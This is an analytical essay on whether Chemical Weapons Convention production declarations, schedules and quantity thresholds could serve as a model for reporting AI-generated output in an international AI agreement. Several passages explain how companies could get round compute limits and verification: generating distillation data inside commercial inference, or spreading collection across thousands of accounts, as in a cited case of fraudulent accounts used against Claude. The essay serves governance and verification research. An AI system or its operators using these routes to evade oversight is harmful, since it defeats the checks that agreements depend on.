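# Chemical Weapons Convention production declarations as a model for reporting AI-generated output

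## What the chemical treaty monitors, and the AI problem it is compared with

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they hold. They must also submit yearly declarations about parts of their civilian chemical industry, including how much of certain chemicals their plants produce. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives these declarations and inspects many of the plants.

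A similar duty for artificial intelligence would require states to report how much text or other data the AI models on their territory generate, much as they now report tonnes of chemicals. Such reports could be useful because one AI model's output can help train the next. If an agreement restricted the development of stronger models but left commercial use alone, a company could generate training data within its commercial service, where nobody would be looking for it. Whether the chemical system can help with this depends on what its negotiators designed it to do.

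### Why a weapons ban reached into civilian industry

Walker, a former head of the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit, worked on the treaty for most of his career. In *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024), he writes that the negotiators' main aim was to destroy existing weapons and the plants that made them. He says an equally important aim was to keep the weapons from re-emerging, which had to extend beyond military sites because the civil chemical industry would still have the basic ingredients.

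Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas, meaning a chemical used to make it. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, it is also an ingredient of water-based inks, dyes and some resins. A ban would have cut off ink makers, but without any controls, anyone who wanted mustard gas could have bought thiodiglycol lawfully. After negotiations that Walker describes as much contested, governments agreed to let the trade continue but monitor it indefinitely through declarations and on-site inspections.

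The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention knew that routine monitoring of declared industry would be incomplete, because covering every site that might serve a secret weapons programme was neither practical nor politically achievable. They therefore added challenge inspections, which a member can request at any facility in another member state where it suspects a violation.

### A weapon defined by its purpose

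Thiodiglycol can be used to make ink or mustard gas, so the treaty defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, and law enforcement.

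This rule makes the ban very wide. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and water companies buy it in bulk, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm or kill, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains in connection with the attack on Douma in Syria. The ban would cover a poison that nobody has yet invented in the same way. The rule also protects lawful users, since possessing a dangerous substance for a permitted purpose is not an offence if the amount is reasonable.

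That last condition matters for any comparison with AI because inspectors can use production figures as evidence, though imperfect, of a purpose they cannot observe. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* uses the name "Principle of Consistency" for the requirement that a state's toxic chemicals be of a type and quantity appropriate to their peaceful purpose. If a dye works makes ten times as much thiodiglycol as its customers buy, the surplus does not prove a weapons programme, but it gives an inspector something to investigate. The case for counting AI output depends on whether a count of generated text could also be evidence of purpose.

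### The Schedules and the plants outside them

No agency could monitor every toxic chemical and precursor, so the treaty lists some of them in three Schedules. The Schedules determine only what states declare and which sites inspectors visit. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on the general purpose criterion, so an unlisted chemical can still be one.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and that have very little peaceful use. One of them is saxitoxin, a natural toxin that laboratories use to calibrate tests for shellfish poisoning. Schedule 2 covers precursors and some agents with a moderate range of commercial uses, thiodiglycol among them. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses very widely, such as triethanolamine. It is a precursor of nitrogen mustard and, according to the OPCW, also an ingredient of shampoo, bubble bath and household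 cleaners. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1, where the treaty caps what each state may make and hold, and progressively looser for Schedules 2 and 3.

States must also declare "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make large amounts of organic chemicals not listed in the Schedules, because these plants could be converted to make listed ones. States have declared thousands of these sites. An AI data centre is more like an OCPF than a laboratory that handles saxitoxin, because its ordinary output is harmless and the concern is what else the same equipment could do.

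### Who collects the figures

The OPCW deals with governments and has no direct relationship with the companies whose chemicals it counts. Its members meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties. A 41-seat Executive Council supervises the work between meetings, and a Technical Secretariat carries it out. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), every member must set up a National Authority to communicate with the OPCW and ensure compliance at home. This office gathers data from companies and files the state's declarations.

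A government needs powers under domestic law to collect company figures, since a treaty between states does not by itself oblige a paint manufacturer to disclose its production. Walker notes that Britain's practice is to wait to ratify a treaty until Parliament has passed the powers to carry it out. India's parliament passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (text on Indian Kanoon) three years after the treaty took effect, and most of the act's provisions came into force only in July 2005. An AI agreement that relied on company figures would face the same delay in every state that lacked a suitable law, and AI output would be changing much faster than the chemical industry.

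### How restricted work could proceed inside permitted service

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. In training, the developer shows the model a great deal of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives that text a higher probability. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, without changing its parameters. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words, and it produces them one at a time. Companies commonly bill by the token, so the industry already has a unit of volume comparable to the tonne in chemical declarations.

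Synthetic data is model output used to train a model. A developer might have a model attempt many mathematics problems, discard the attempts that reach a wrong answer, and train on the rest. Training a different, usually weaker, model on those answers is called distillation, and the model that wrote them is called the teacher. A worked solution to an algebra problem reads the same whether it is meant for a schoolchild or a training program, so the text of an answer need not show that it will be used for training.

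The quantities need not stand out either. In an invented example with modest figures, a training set of a million worked solutions, each 2,000 tokens long, comes to 2 billion tokens. A commercial service with ten million daily users who each receive 1,000 tokens produces 10 billion tokens a day. The training set equals a fifth of one day's traffic, or about 0.05 per cent of a year's.

No comparable agreement on AI is in force, but a detailed draft shows what one might contain. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Its text is presented as an illustration and its numbers as guesses. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require states to report many smaller ones in advance.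 All but the smallest clusters of AI chips would have to be kept in declared facilities, where an international agency would try to tell "permitted inference from prohibited training". The agency would have a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, a structure much like the OPCW's.

The draft treats improvements in methods of "data generation" as restricted research, and it gives the agency's staff supervised access to all the data in training runs that states must report. But having a model generate data by known methods is inference, which the draft permits. A company could have its best model write two billion tokens of algebra, then store the result, sell it to a developer in a state outside the agreement, or use it in training runs small enough to need no report. Operators may have to declare their workloads, but the draft leaves the content of those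 declarations to the agency.

Data can still pose a risk when the limit on training holds, because the draft's limit counts only the computation of a training run, which it defines as a process that optimises a model's parameters. In distillation, much of the valuable work happens earlier, while the teacher model is producing its answers, and the draft's definition excludes that work as inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names distillation among the techniques for getting round computation thresholds, and finds that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of checking that developers have not done so. A limit that leaves out the teacher's contribution will understate what went into the student model, though how much capability the student can gain for a given amount of training is an empirical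 question, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

Most work on verification is about detecting hidden training rather than the generation of synthetic data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that a state in control of its own data centres could blur the difference between training and inference, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training hidden in a declared inference workload. A company generating synthetic data has no training to hide at the site, so the meter would correctly classify the workload as inference.

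A generation declaration, a hypothetical counterpart of the chemical declaration, would be meant to fill this gap. An operator would state at regular intervals how much output it had generated, with which model and for what purpose. An agency could then ask whether a company's strongest model had produced far more than its customers plausibly wanted, or had done much of its work for the company's own researchers. The tonnage figures for thiodiglycol allow the same kind of question. Operators could report volume fairly easily, but purpose would be harder because a company that sells access to its model often does not know what its customers do with the answers.

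### What earlier comparisons took from the treaty

The literature on AI agreements has discussed the CWC for several years, mostly as a model for institutions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed some of its principles for a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. Wasil and colleagues studied the OPCW and four other security arrangements, examining what powers each had, who governed it and what happened when a state broke the rules.

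The most useful comparison for a reporting duty is a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Since 1987 it has asked its members for annual reports on laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, but it has no inspectors to check them. The Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. Defectors exposed it. A declaration of AI-generated output that nobody could check would be more like those reports than like anything in the chemical system.

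Inspection has its own limits. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), an article in *Lawfare*, examines the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and focuses on what happens after a violation is found. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia's support for Syria in the UN Security Council blocked stronger action. Better declarations would not have fixed this weakness in enforcement.

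Two other works come closer to the treaty's treatment of industry. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want the means to pause large training runs worldwide. They see a strong analogy between controlling computing power and the CWC's control of precursor chemicals. States would declare their data centres and enter their chips in a global registry, and inspectors would use cloud companies' usage logs to help check what the machines were doing. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They recommend a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Its main source of information would be continuous remote monitoring.

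Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that dual use is harder to handle in AI, because sarin has no civilian use while a cluster of AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. They are right about sarin, but most of what the OPCW monitors in industry is closer to thiodiglycol, a precursor with a large lawful market, so chemical monitoring is harder than their argument suggests. A more exact comparison is between such a precursor and generated text that also has a large lawful market.

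The closest work to a part-by-part test is about nuclear inspection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit becomes an inventory of a data centre's hardware, including its memory and cooling systems. Krawec rates the inventory's feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand it. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) proposes a different use for the OPCW, in which AI companies would bring it their tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

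None of these works proposes reporting how much a model generates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) does not include such reporting among its ten methods either, although it notes that an agreement might restrict the types of data used in training. The generation declaration and the detailed matching of its parts to the chemical system are therefore an analytical exercise, not a plan that a government or institute has proposed.

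The omission has a fairly good reason. Ansari explains that proposals concentrate on computing power because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the operations can be counted. Only the last of these applies to generated text, whose tokens are easy to count as a model produces them. A finished data set draws no power and needs no special chip, and anyone with a copy can make another.

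## Deciding what must be declared: lists and quantity thresholds

Most chemical plants never appear in a declaration under the CWC. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a guide for companies from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reports that the United States had more than 12,000 chemical plants. About 600 facilities had to submit declarations and were open to inspection, and only about 75 of those dealt with chemicals on the treaty's lists.

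The treaty uses two filters to get from 12,000 to 600. The Schedules name the chemicals that matter most, and quantity thresholds exempt sites that handle only a little of them or make only modest amounts of other organic chemicals. A duty to report AI output would need similar filters. Without them, every firm with a customer-service chatbot would have to file, and the agency would receive far more reports than it could read.

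### The treaty's quantities

The figures for the Schedules come from the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Part VI covers Schedule 1, Part VII covers Schedule 2, and Part VIII covers Schedule 3. The figures for OCPFs come from *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000 Threshold*, a note by India's National Authority (NACWC). All figures are annual quantities.

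| Category | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, at certain facilities | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: the toxic chemicals amiton and PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as triethanolamine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF: all unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
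| OCPF: one unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The declaration threshold for Schedule 1 chemicals depends on the type of facility. A state may run one "single small-scale facility", with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each, and must declare it however little it makes. One further facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and it must also be declared whatever its output. Facilities that make the chemicals for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals need not be declared if they make less than 100 g a year, and none may make more than 10 kg a year. A state may never hold more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

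The schedules also differ in which activities count. For Schedule 2, a site adds up what it produces, processes or consumes, and must declare if the total passed the threshold in any of the last three years or is expected to next year. For Schedule 3, only production counts. An ink maker that uses two tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, therefore has to declare it. A shampoo maker can buy a thousand tonnes of triethanolamine, which is on Schedule 3, from a domestic supplier without declaring it.

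### Why the thresholds differ so much

The largest threshold is two million times the smallest because the treaty's criteria for the lists include commercial volume as well as risk. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, reprints these criteria: industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, but it may make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

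The more dangerous chemicals are mostly made lawfully in smaller amounts, so the thresholds impose little burden. Almost nobody makes saxitoxin, so a 100 g limit on it affects very few producers. The same limit on triethanolamine would bring in every small producer and give inspectors very little useful information, since a weapons programme would need a large amount and would still have to turn it into nitrogen mustard.

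The lower OCPF threshold for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine follows the same reasoning. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. A plant that already handles these elements in bulk is closer to being able to make an agent than a butanol plant is. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt.

India's National Authority (NACWC) says in *Thresholds* that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but a little under seven for Schedule 3, and an ordinary OCPF becomes open to inspection at the same 200 tonnes at which it must declare. Where the inspection threshold is higher, the OPCW knows about some sites that it does not routinely visit. Declarations widen coverage at a much lower cost than inspections would.

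### Dilute mixtures

Listed chemicals often come in mixtures, and a rule that counted every trace would require a cleaning-products warehouse to file declarations. Under the treaty, states generally need not declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless the mixture's total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical pose a risk to the treaty's purpose.

The treaty left the numbers to later guidelines, and the member states took years to agree on them. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) sets out the result:

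- For Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors, a mixture containing 30 per cent or less is exempt. The members settled this in 2000.
- For the Schedule 2 toxic chemicals (BZ, amiton and PFIB), a mixture containing 1 per cent or less is exempt.
- Between 1 and 10 per cent of those toxic chemicals, production, processing and consumption are exempt only if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and 1 tonne for the others. This rule dates from 2009.

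When a mixture exceeds these concentration limits, the state reports only the weight of the listed chemical in it. In the handbook's example, an import of 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40 per cent triethanolamine counts as 40.0 tonnes. Unlisted organic chemicals have no concentration limit.

Governments have not always used the same concentration thresholds. In 2006 BIS still told American companies that mixtures with less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical were exempt, so a 50 per cent mixture could have to be declared in one country but not in another.

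The exemption for low concentrations assumes that dilution offers some protection, because undoing it takes chemical work. That assumption fails for text. Suppose a company generates a training set on the same servers that answer the public, and the set makes up a thousandth of one per cent of the month's output. The company can still retrieve the whole set with a short database query, because each answer went to a known account. A similar exemption for AI output would therefore exclude the case that a generation declaration is meant to cover. Tokens would have to count when the model produces them, regardless of how much other output it produces.

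### An AI version of the lists

A company can tell whether a chemical is on a Schedule from the chemical itself. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* has the company first look up the chemical's registry number. If the number is not listed, the company checks the molecule for phosphorus, sulphur, fluorine, arsenic or nitrogen and compares it with the listed families. Two laboratories that follow these steps should get the same answer.

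Text has no structure of this kind. A strong model and a weak one can write the same proof word for word. An AI list would therefore have to be based on facts the operator knows when it generates the text. Two of these facts are relevant to how useful the text is for training.

One criterion for listing is the capability of the teacher model. A student model learns more from a teacher that can solve problems the student cannot, so people who collect training data seek out more capable teachers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax, which was using Claude models as teachers, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A list could rank models by the computation used to train them or by their scores on agreed tests.

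The other is the kind of output. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer. An agent transcript records a model carrying out a task in many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, editing the code and running the tests. Chat is the ordinary finished answer. Traces and transcripts show a student model how to reach a result, whereas chat often gives only the result. Anthropic found that developers copying Claude mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use.

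Lists modeled on the Schedules might look like this. The token figures are invented, but the ratios between their declaration and inspection thresholds roughly match those for chemicals.

| Chemical parallel | Teacher model | Kind of output | Declare above, per year | Inspect above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A model over the agreement's limit, kept for approved research | Any | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
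| Schedule 2 | The strongest models in commercial service | Reasoning traces, agent transcripts | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Schedule 3 | The strongest models in commercial service | Chat | 100 billion | 700 billion |
| OCPF | Weaker models | Any | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |

Operators could fill in much of this from records they already keep. Firebase's *Count tokens for Gemini models*, a manual for software developers who use Google's models, shows that Google returns separate counts for the prompt, the answer and the "thinking" tokens in between. However, a customer can ask a model to explain its reasoning step by step in the answer itself, and the count would then record a reasoning trace as chat.

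The chemical rules also offer two options for who should declare. A duty like Schedule 3's would fall only on producers (the companies that run the models), while one like Schedule 2's would also cover consumers (anyone who trains a model on the output). Concern about training data favors the Schedule 2 approach, although that approach would cover far more parties.

### The objection that AI is uniquely dual-use

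Andersson Sundén and colleagues object that dual use makes AI harder to control than chemicals, but this objection is weakest for Schedule 3 chemicals. The treaty's criteria for Schedule 3 expressly allow for production in large commercial quantities. Phosgene, which is listed there along with hydrogen cyanide, was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The BIS guide rates the commercial use of Schedule 3 chemicals as high, and gives the same rating to the unlisted organic chemicals that OCPFs make. The negotiators expected dual use and dealt with it by setting high thresholds and asking for less information. Industry has operated under these rules since 1997.

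A reasoning trace can help either a schoolchild or a training run, but this alone does not invalidate the comparison. Two differences weaken it more.

The grading of the Schedules depends on the most dangerous chemicals being the least traded. For AI output, the relationship is nearly the reverse. Reasoning traces and agent transcripts from the best models are the most useful for training, and business customers increasingly pay for them. *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model for software engineering and other complex work, processed more than 100 trillion tokens in roughly its first two weeks. A low threshold on this kind of output would affect the centre of the market.

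A reporting regime could treat all AI-generated output like a Schedule 3 chemical and set a high threshold for declaration. This is safe only if small amounts are fairly harmless, as they are with triethanolamine. Whether that holds for generated text depends on how much of it is useful for training and how much it costs.

### A worked example: 32 billion tokens

The example's size comes from a real case. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Claude and train their own models on them.

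Converting this into tokens and dollars requires assuming that each answer is 2,000 tokens long, since Anthropic published no token counts, and that all the accounts did equal work. It also requires assuming a price of $15 per million output tokens, which Faisal gives as the current list price of Gemini 4 Neon.

- Volume: 16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens.
- Per account: 32 billion ÷ 24,000 = about 1.3 million tokens.
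- Cost: 32,000 million-token units × $15 = $480,000, or $20 an account.

The prompts would add only $24,000, at 500 tokens each and Neon's input price of $3 per million. The assumed length of each exchange matters more, because agents often write a great deal. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total rises to 160 billion tokens and $2.4 million, which is still only $100 an account.

These sums are small for an industry that spends billions on chips, and the volumes are small too. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that by October 2026 Google's model APIs, which other companies' software uses to call its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. On the assumptions above, three developers' entire collection equals about one minute of that traffic.

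Google's broadest published total is larger still, at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. The 32 billion tokens are about a hundred-thousandth of that. Google's chief executive gave the total in *I/O 2026*, a speech to developers (Pichai, 2026).

This comparison may understate the example's share of output, because Google counts tokens "processed", which may well include customers' prompts as well as the models' output. The news site The Decoder complained that Google's figures for its largest customers also did not separate input from output. If only a tenth of the API traffic were output, the example would equal ten minutes of output instead of one. Published totals are therefore a poor basis for a threshold, although Google evidently has the output count in its systems.

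At this scale, a threshold on operators would only pick out the large providers, which anyone could name without it. If all of Google's API traffic were of the kind in the Schedule 2 row of the invented lists, the company would pass the inspection threshold of 10 billion tokens in under twenty seconds. Google would have to declare, and so would every other large provider. Under the treaty, states report quantities to three significant figures. A provider with a yearly total of 38.4 quadrillion tokens, twelve times Google's monthly figure, would therefore round to the nearest 100 trillion, and a difference of 32 billion tokens would be lost in the rounding.

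A threshold on customers has a different problem, because a customer can easily split its use among many accounts. To stay below 1 tonne of thiodiglycol at every site, a chemical company would have to build or rent more sites, each with its own vessels and staff. The developers in Anthropic's case spread their requests over thousands of accounts, and an average account used $20 worth of output. An agency could add up the output of accounts under common ownership, just as the treaty treats plants under one operational control as a single site, but it would first have to know who owned each account.

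A fixed number would also go out of date quickly. In Rijo's figures, API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion in a year. Part of such growth comes from models that write more for the same request. When Google's monthly total reached 1.3 quadrillion tokens, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* attributed the rise mostly to reasoning models, which do much more internal calculation per question. Customers who changed nothing about their work could therefore cross a threshold they had been well below when it took effect.

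Making the threshold a share of traffic would stop the drift but would open a much larger loophole. One per cent of Google's API traffic is now about 14 trillion tokens a month, more than 400 times the amount in the example.

### How little generated data can be enough

The example shows what three developers thought worth collecting, but useful sets can be far smaller. In the best-known demonstration, *s1* (early 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues gathered about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, had a Google model write out its reasoning for each, and kept 1,000 of the results. They then fine-tuned an existing open model on those 1,000 (trained it a little further), which took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

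The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and to 57 per cent when the researchers made the model think for longer. When trained on all 59,000 examples instead of the chosen 1,000, the model answered only one more of the 30 questions correctly. Training on 1,000 random examples gave clearly worse results, so much of the benefit came from how the examples were selected.

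If each trace is 5,000 tokens long, the final set comes to 5 million tokens, or $75 at Neon's output price. Counting the discarded traces, the researchers would have generated about 300 million tokens, worth roughly $4,400. A generation declaration would report the larger figure, because it covers everything the model writes, including what the developer discards. That figure is still well under the 1 billion tokens at which the invented Schedule 2 row begins. The training was also far below the threshold at which the draft treaty described earlier would ban a training run. Assuming the chips ran at full speed, it used about 1/40,000 of that amount of computation.

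DeepSeek got better results with more data. Its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 describes fine-tuning several smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning generated by R1. One model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on the same competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of that size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without a teacher. At 5,000 tokens a sample, the data would come to 4 billion tokens and cost $60,000.

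The student models had already learned a great deal from ordinary training, however, and the *s1* data probably brought out mathematical ability that was mostly there. A thousand traces would not make a weak model good, and scoring well in a competition takes much narrower ability than the kind that would matter most for an agreement. Building a model largely on synthetic data takes much more of it; Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes about 400 billion tokens.

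In 2026, Anthropic attributed the collection of over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that is over 300 million tokens for DeepSeek and over 26 billion for MiniMax. Anthropic did not measure how much any of the three gained, so the figures cannot show the smallest amount that would have worked.

The useful quantities range from a few million tokens, for teaching one skill to a capable student model, to hundreds of billions, for a large part of a model's training. No single threshold fits a range that wide. The treaty's thresholds also vary, but its negotiators could set each one for a particular chemical. The same reasoning trace, by contrast, may be part of a set of a thousand or a billion, and how much it adds depends on the student model.

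### Whom a threshold would catch

A threshold of a trillion tokens a year per customer would be easy to run because an agency could cope with the number of companies above it. According to Pichai, more than 375 Google Cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the twelve months to May 2026. The investor Tunguz reports from company earnings calls that Microsoft expected over 250 of its customers to pass the same mark in a year. Even if no company is in both groups, the total is a little over 600, about the number of declared American chemical facilities in 2006.

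But this threshold would catch very little. Everything described in the last two sections is below a trillion tokens, including all of Phi-4's synthetic data. The companies above the threshold would mostly be lawful businesses with a lot of software to write or documents to read.

A threshold of 32 billion tokens a year would cover a repeat of the Claude case if the developers used a single account, which they had good reason not to do. It would also cover most of the 600 and an unknown number of smaller customers. Some of the 600 might fall below it if output made up less than 3.2 per cent of their trillion tokens, as it could for a customer whose coding agents reread thousands of lines to change one.

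To catch one average account from the Claude case, the threshold would have to be about 1.3 million tokens, or roughly $20 of output. Google alone has 8.5 million developers who use its models each month. In May its APIs were handling about 820 trillion tokens a month, or nearly 100 million per developer. The typical developer uses much less, because the largest customers raise that average a lot and the total probably includes input. Still, a threshold this low would plausibly make millions of people file declarations, nearly all of them about ordinary work.

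None of this covers a company that runs the model and generates data for itself, which is the main worry. Pichai said that Google was processing more than three trillion tokens a day internally through its AI developer tools, up from half a trillion in March. At that rate, the 32 billion tokens would take about fifteen minutes. An agency could reasonably ask companies to report internal use separately, and might question a sudden rise. Google's sixfold rise took a couple of months, however, and Pichai attributed it to its programmers adopting a new tool.

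The treaty avoids this difficulty for sites that have made a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical for weapons purposes since 1946. States must declare all of these sites, and the OPCW handbook lists no quantity threshold or concentration limit for them. An AI agreement could likewise base declarations on purpose. It could require operators to declare all output generated to train another model, even a set as small as the thousand traces of *s1*, and set a high threshold for ordinary service or exempt it. That would spare nearly all lawful users, but the system would depend on operators stating the purpose truthfully and on someone being able to tell when they had not.

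## What a declaration contains, who files it and when

Chemical declarations already include an entry for purpose, and an AI agreement that based declarations on purpose would rely on the same kind of entry. A hypothetical plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, in 2025 shows how much the OPCW learns from that entry and how the rest of the paperwork works. The plant's output is far above both thresholds.

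### One year's output, up to three filings

The company has to report its production before it happens, and one year's output can appear in three filings over 17 months. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare the Schedule 3 production it expects at each site at least 60 days before the year begins, so the forecast for 2025 was due at the start of November 2024. The actual amount is due within 90 days after the year ends, which for 2025 means by 31 March 2026. If the company decides in between to make more than it forecast, and the increase moves it into a higher reporting range, the state must declare the change at least five days before the extra work starts.

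The deadlines below come from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) and, for Schedule 1, from Tanzman and Kellman's seminar paper *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000).

| | Past year | Coming year | Changes to plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | Within 90 days of year end | 90 days before it begins | 180 days before a change to the facility |
| Schedule 2 and 3 sites | Within 90 days of year end | 60 days before it begins | Five days before the activity starts |
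| OCPFs | Within 90 days of year end | None | None |
| National totals, Schedules 2 and 3 | Within 90 days of year end | None | None |

The company sends its figures to the National Authority, which in Britain is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The department's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) describe the procedure for national totals. The authority serves a legal notice under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the organisation fills in an online form, which someone with legal authority to act for it must sign. It is an offence to miss the deadline without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information.

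The National Authority then files the declaration with the OPCW, which Britain does through an encrypted exchange system. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 41 states used this system for their 2023 data. States can also post unclassified paper forms, though the handbook asks them never to use red paper because staff have to scan the pages. A diplomat must deliver confidential paper declarations by hand to OPCW headquarters, by appointment.

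If a declaration is incomplete or looks wrong, the Technical Secretariat asks the state to clarify, and the Executive Council has urged states to reply within 90 days. If the state still has not replied and the missing detail determines whether inspectors may visit a site, the Secretariat reports this to the Council. A simple query about one plant can therefore take as long to settle as the original filing took.

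### What the form contains and who sees it

For the triethanolamine plant, the state would declare:

- **Site:** its name, owner or operator and address, and how many plants there also fall under Schedule 2.
- **Plant:** its name, operator, building number and main activities.
- **Chemical:** its scientific and trade names, structural formula and registry number.
- **Amount:** "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes".
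- **Purpose:** one or more of three codes.

The purpose codes cover use in the same process, storage and later use on the site, and transfer to other industry. They record only where the chemical goes next, so a tonne sold to a shampoo maker and a tonne sold to a front company for a weapons programme would both count as transfers to other industry. Schedule 2 sites must give more detail, including where they sent the chemical and what type of final product it went into, but Tanzman and Kellman note that they must do so only if they know.

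Schedule 3 declarations also give amounts less precisely. A Schedule 2 site reports its quantities to three significant figures, while a Schedule 3 site picks one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more. This is probably because the OPCW mainly needs to know whether a site exceeds 200 tonnes, the threshold for inspection. Above that, an exact figure would add little evidence about a chemical that industry makes in bulk, and it could be useful to a competitor. With these ranges, the invented plant could go from 1,100 tonnes a year to 9,900 without changing its entry.

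Other governments see even less. On request, the Secretariat gives them the site's name, operator and address, the plant's name and main activities, and the identity of the chemical. It leaves out the amount, the purpose and the building number. The public can't see even an unclassified document unless the state that filed the information agrees.

Each state decides how confidential its own declarations are, using three levels that the OPCW calls "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected". The handbook's examples of "highly protected" information include a detailed list of customers with the amount sold to each. Inspectors would normally see such a list only during a visit, and it may stay at the plant when they leave.

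### National totals and the load on one country

Site declarations miss firms that stay below the threshold, so states must also report national totals. If forty ink makers each use half a tonne of thiodiglycol a year, none has to declare its site, but the state must report the 20 tonnes they use together. The totals cover production, imports and exports for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, plus processing and consumption for Schedule 2. The OPCW receives no company names with these figures, but if a country has only one producer, the national total reveals that company's output more precisely than its site declaration does.

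The treaty lets governments decide how to collect the data. Britain requires every organisation that handles these chemicals in a declarable way to report, however small the quantity, and to name the British companies it bought them from and sold them to. The OPCW needs only the total, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says it wants the names so that it can find other companies that should be reporting.

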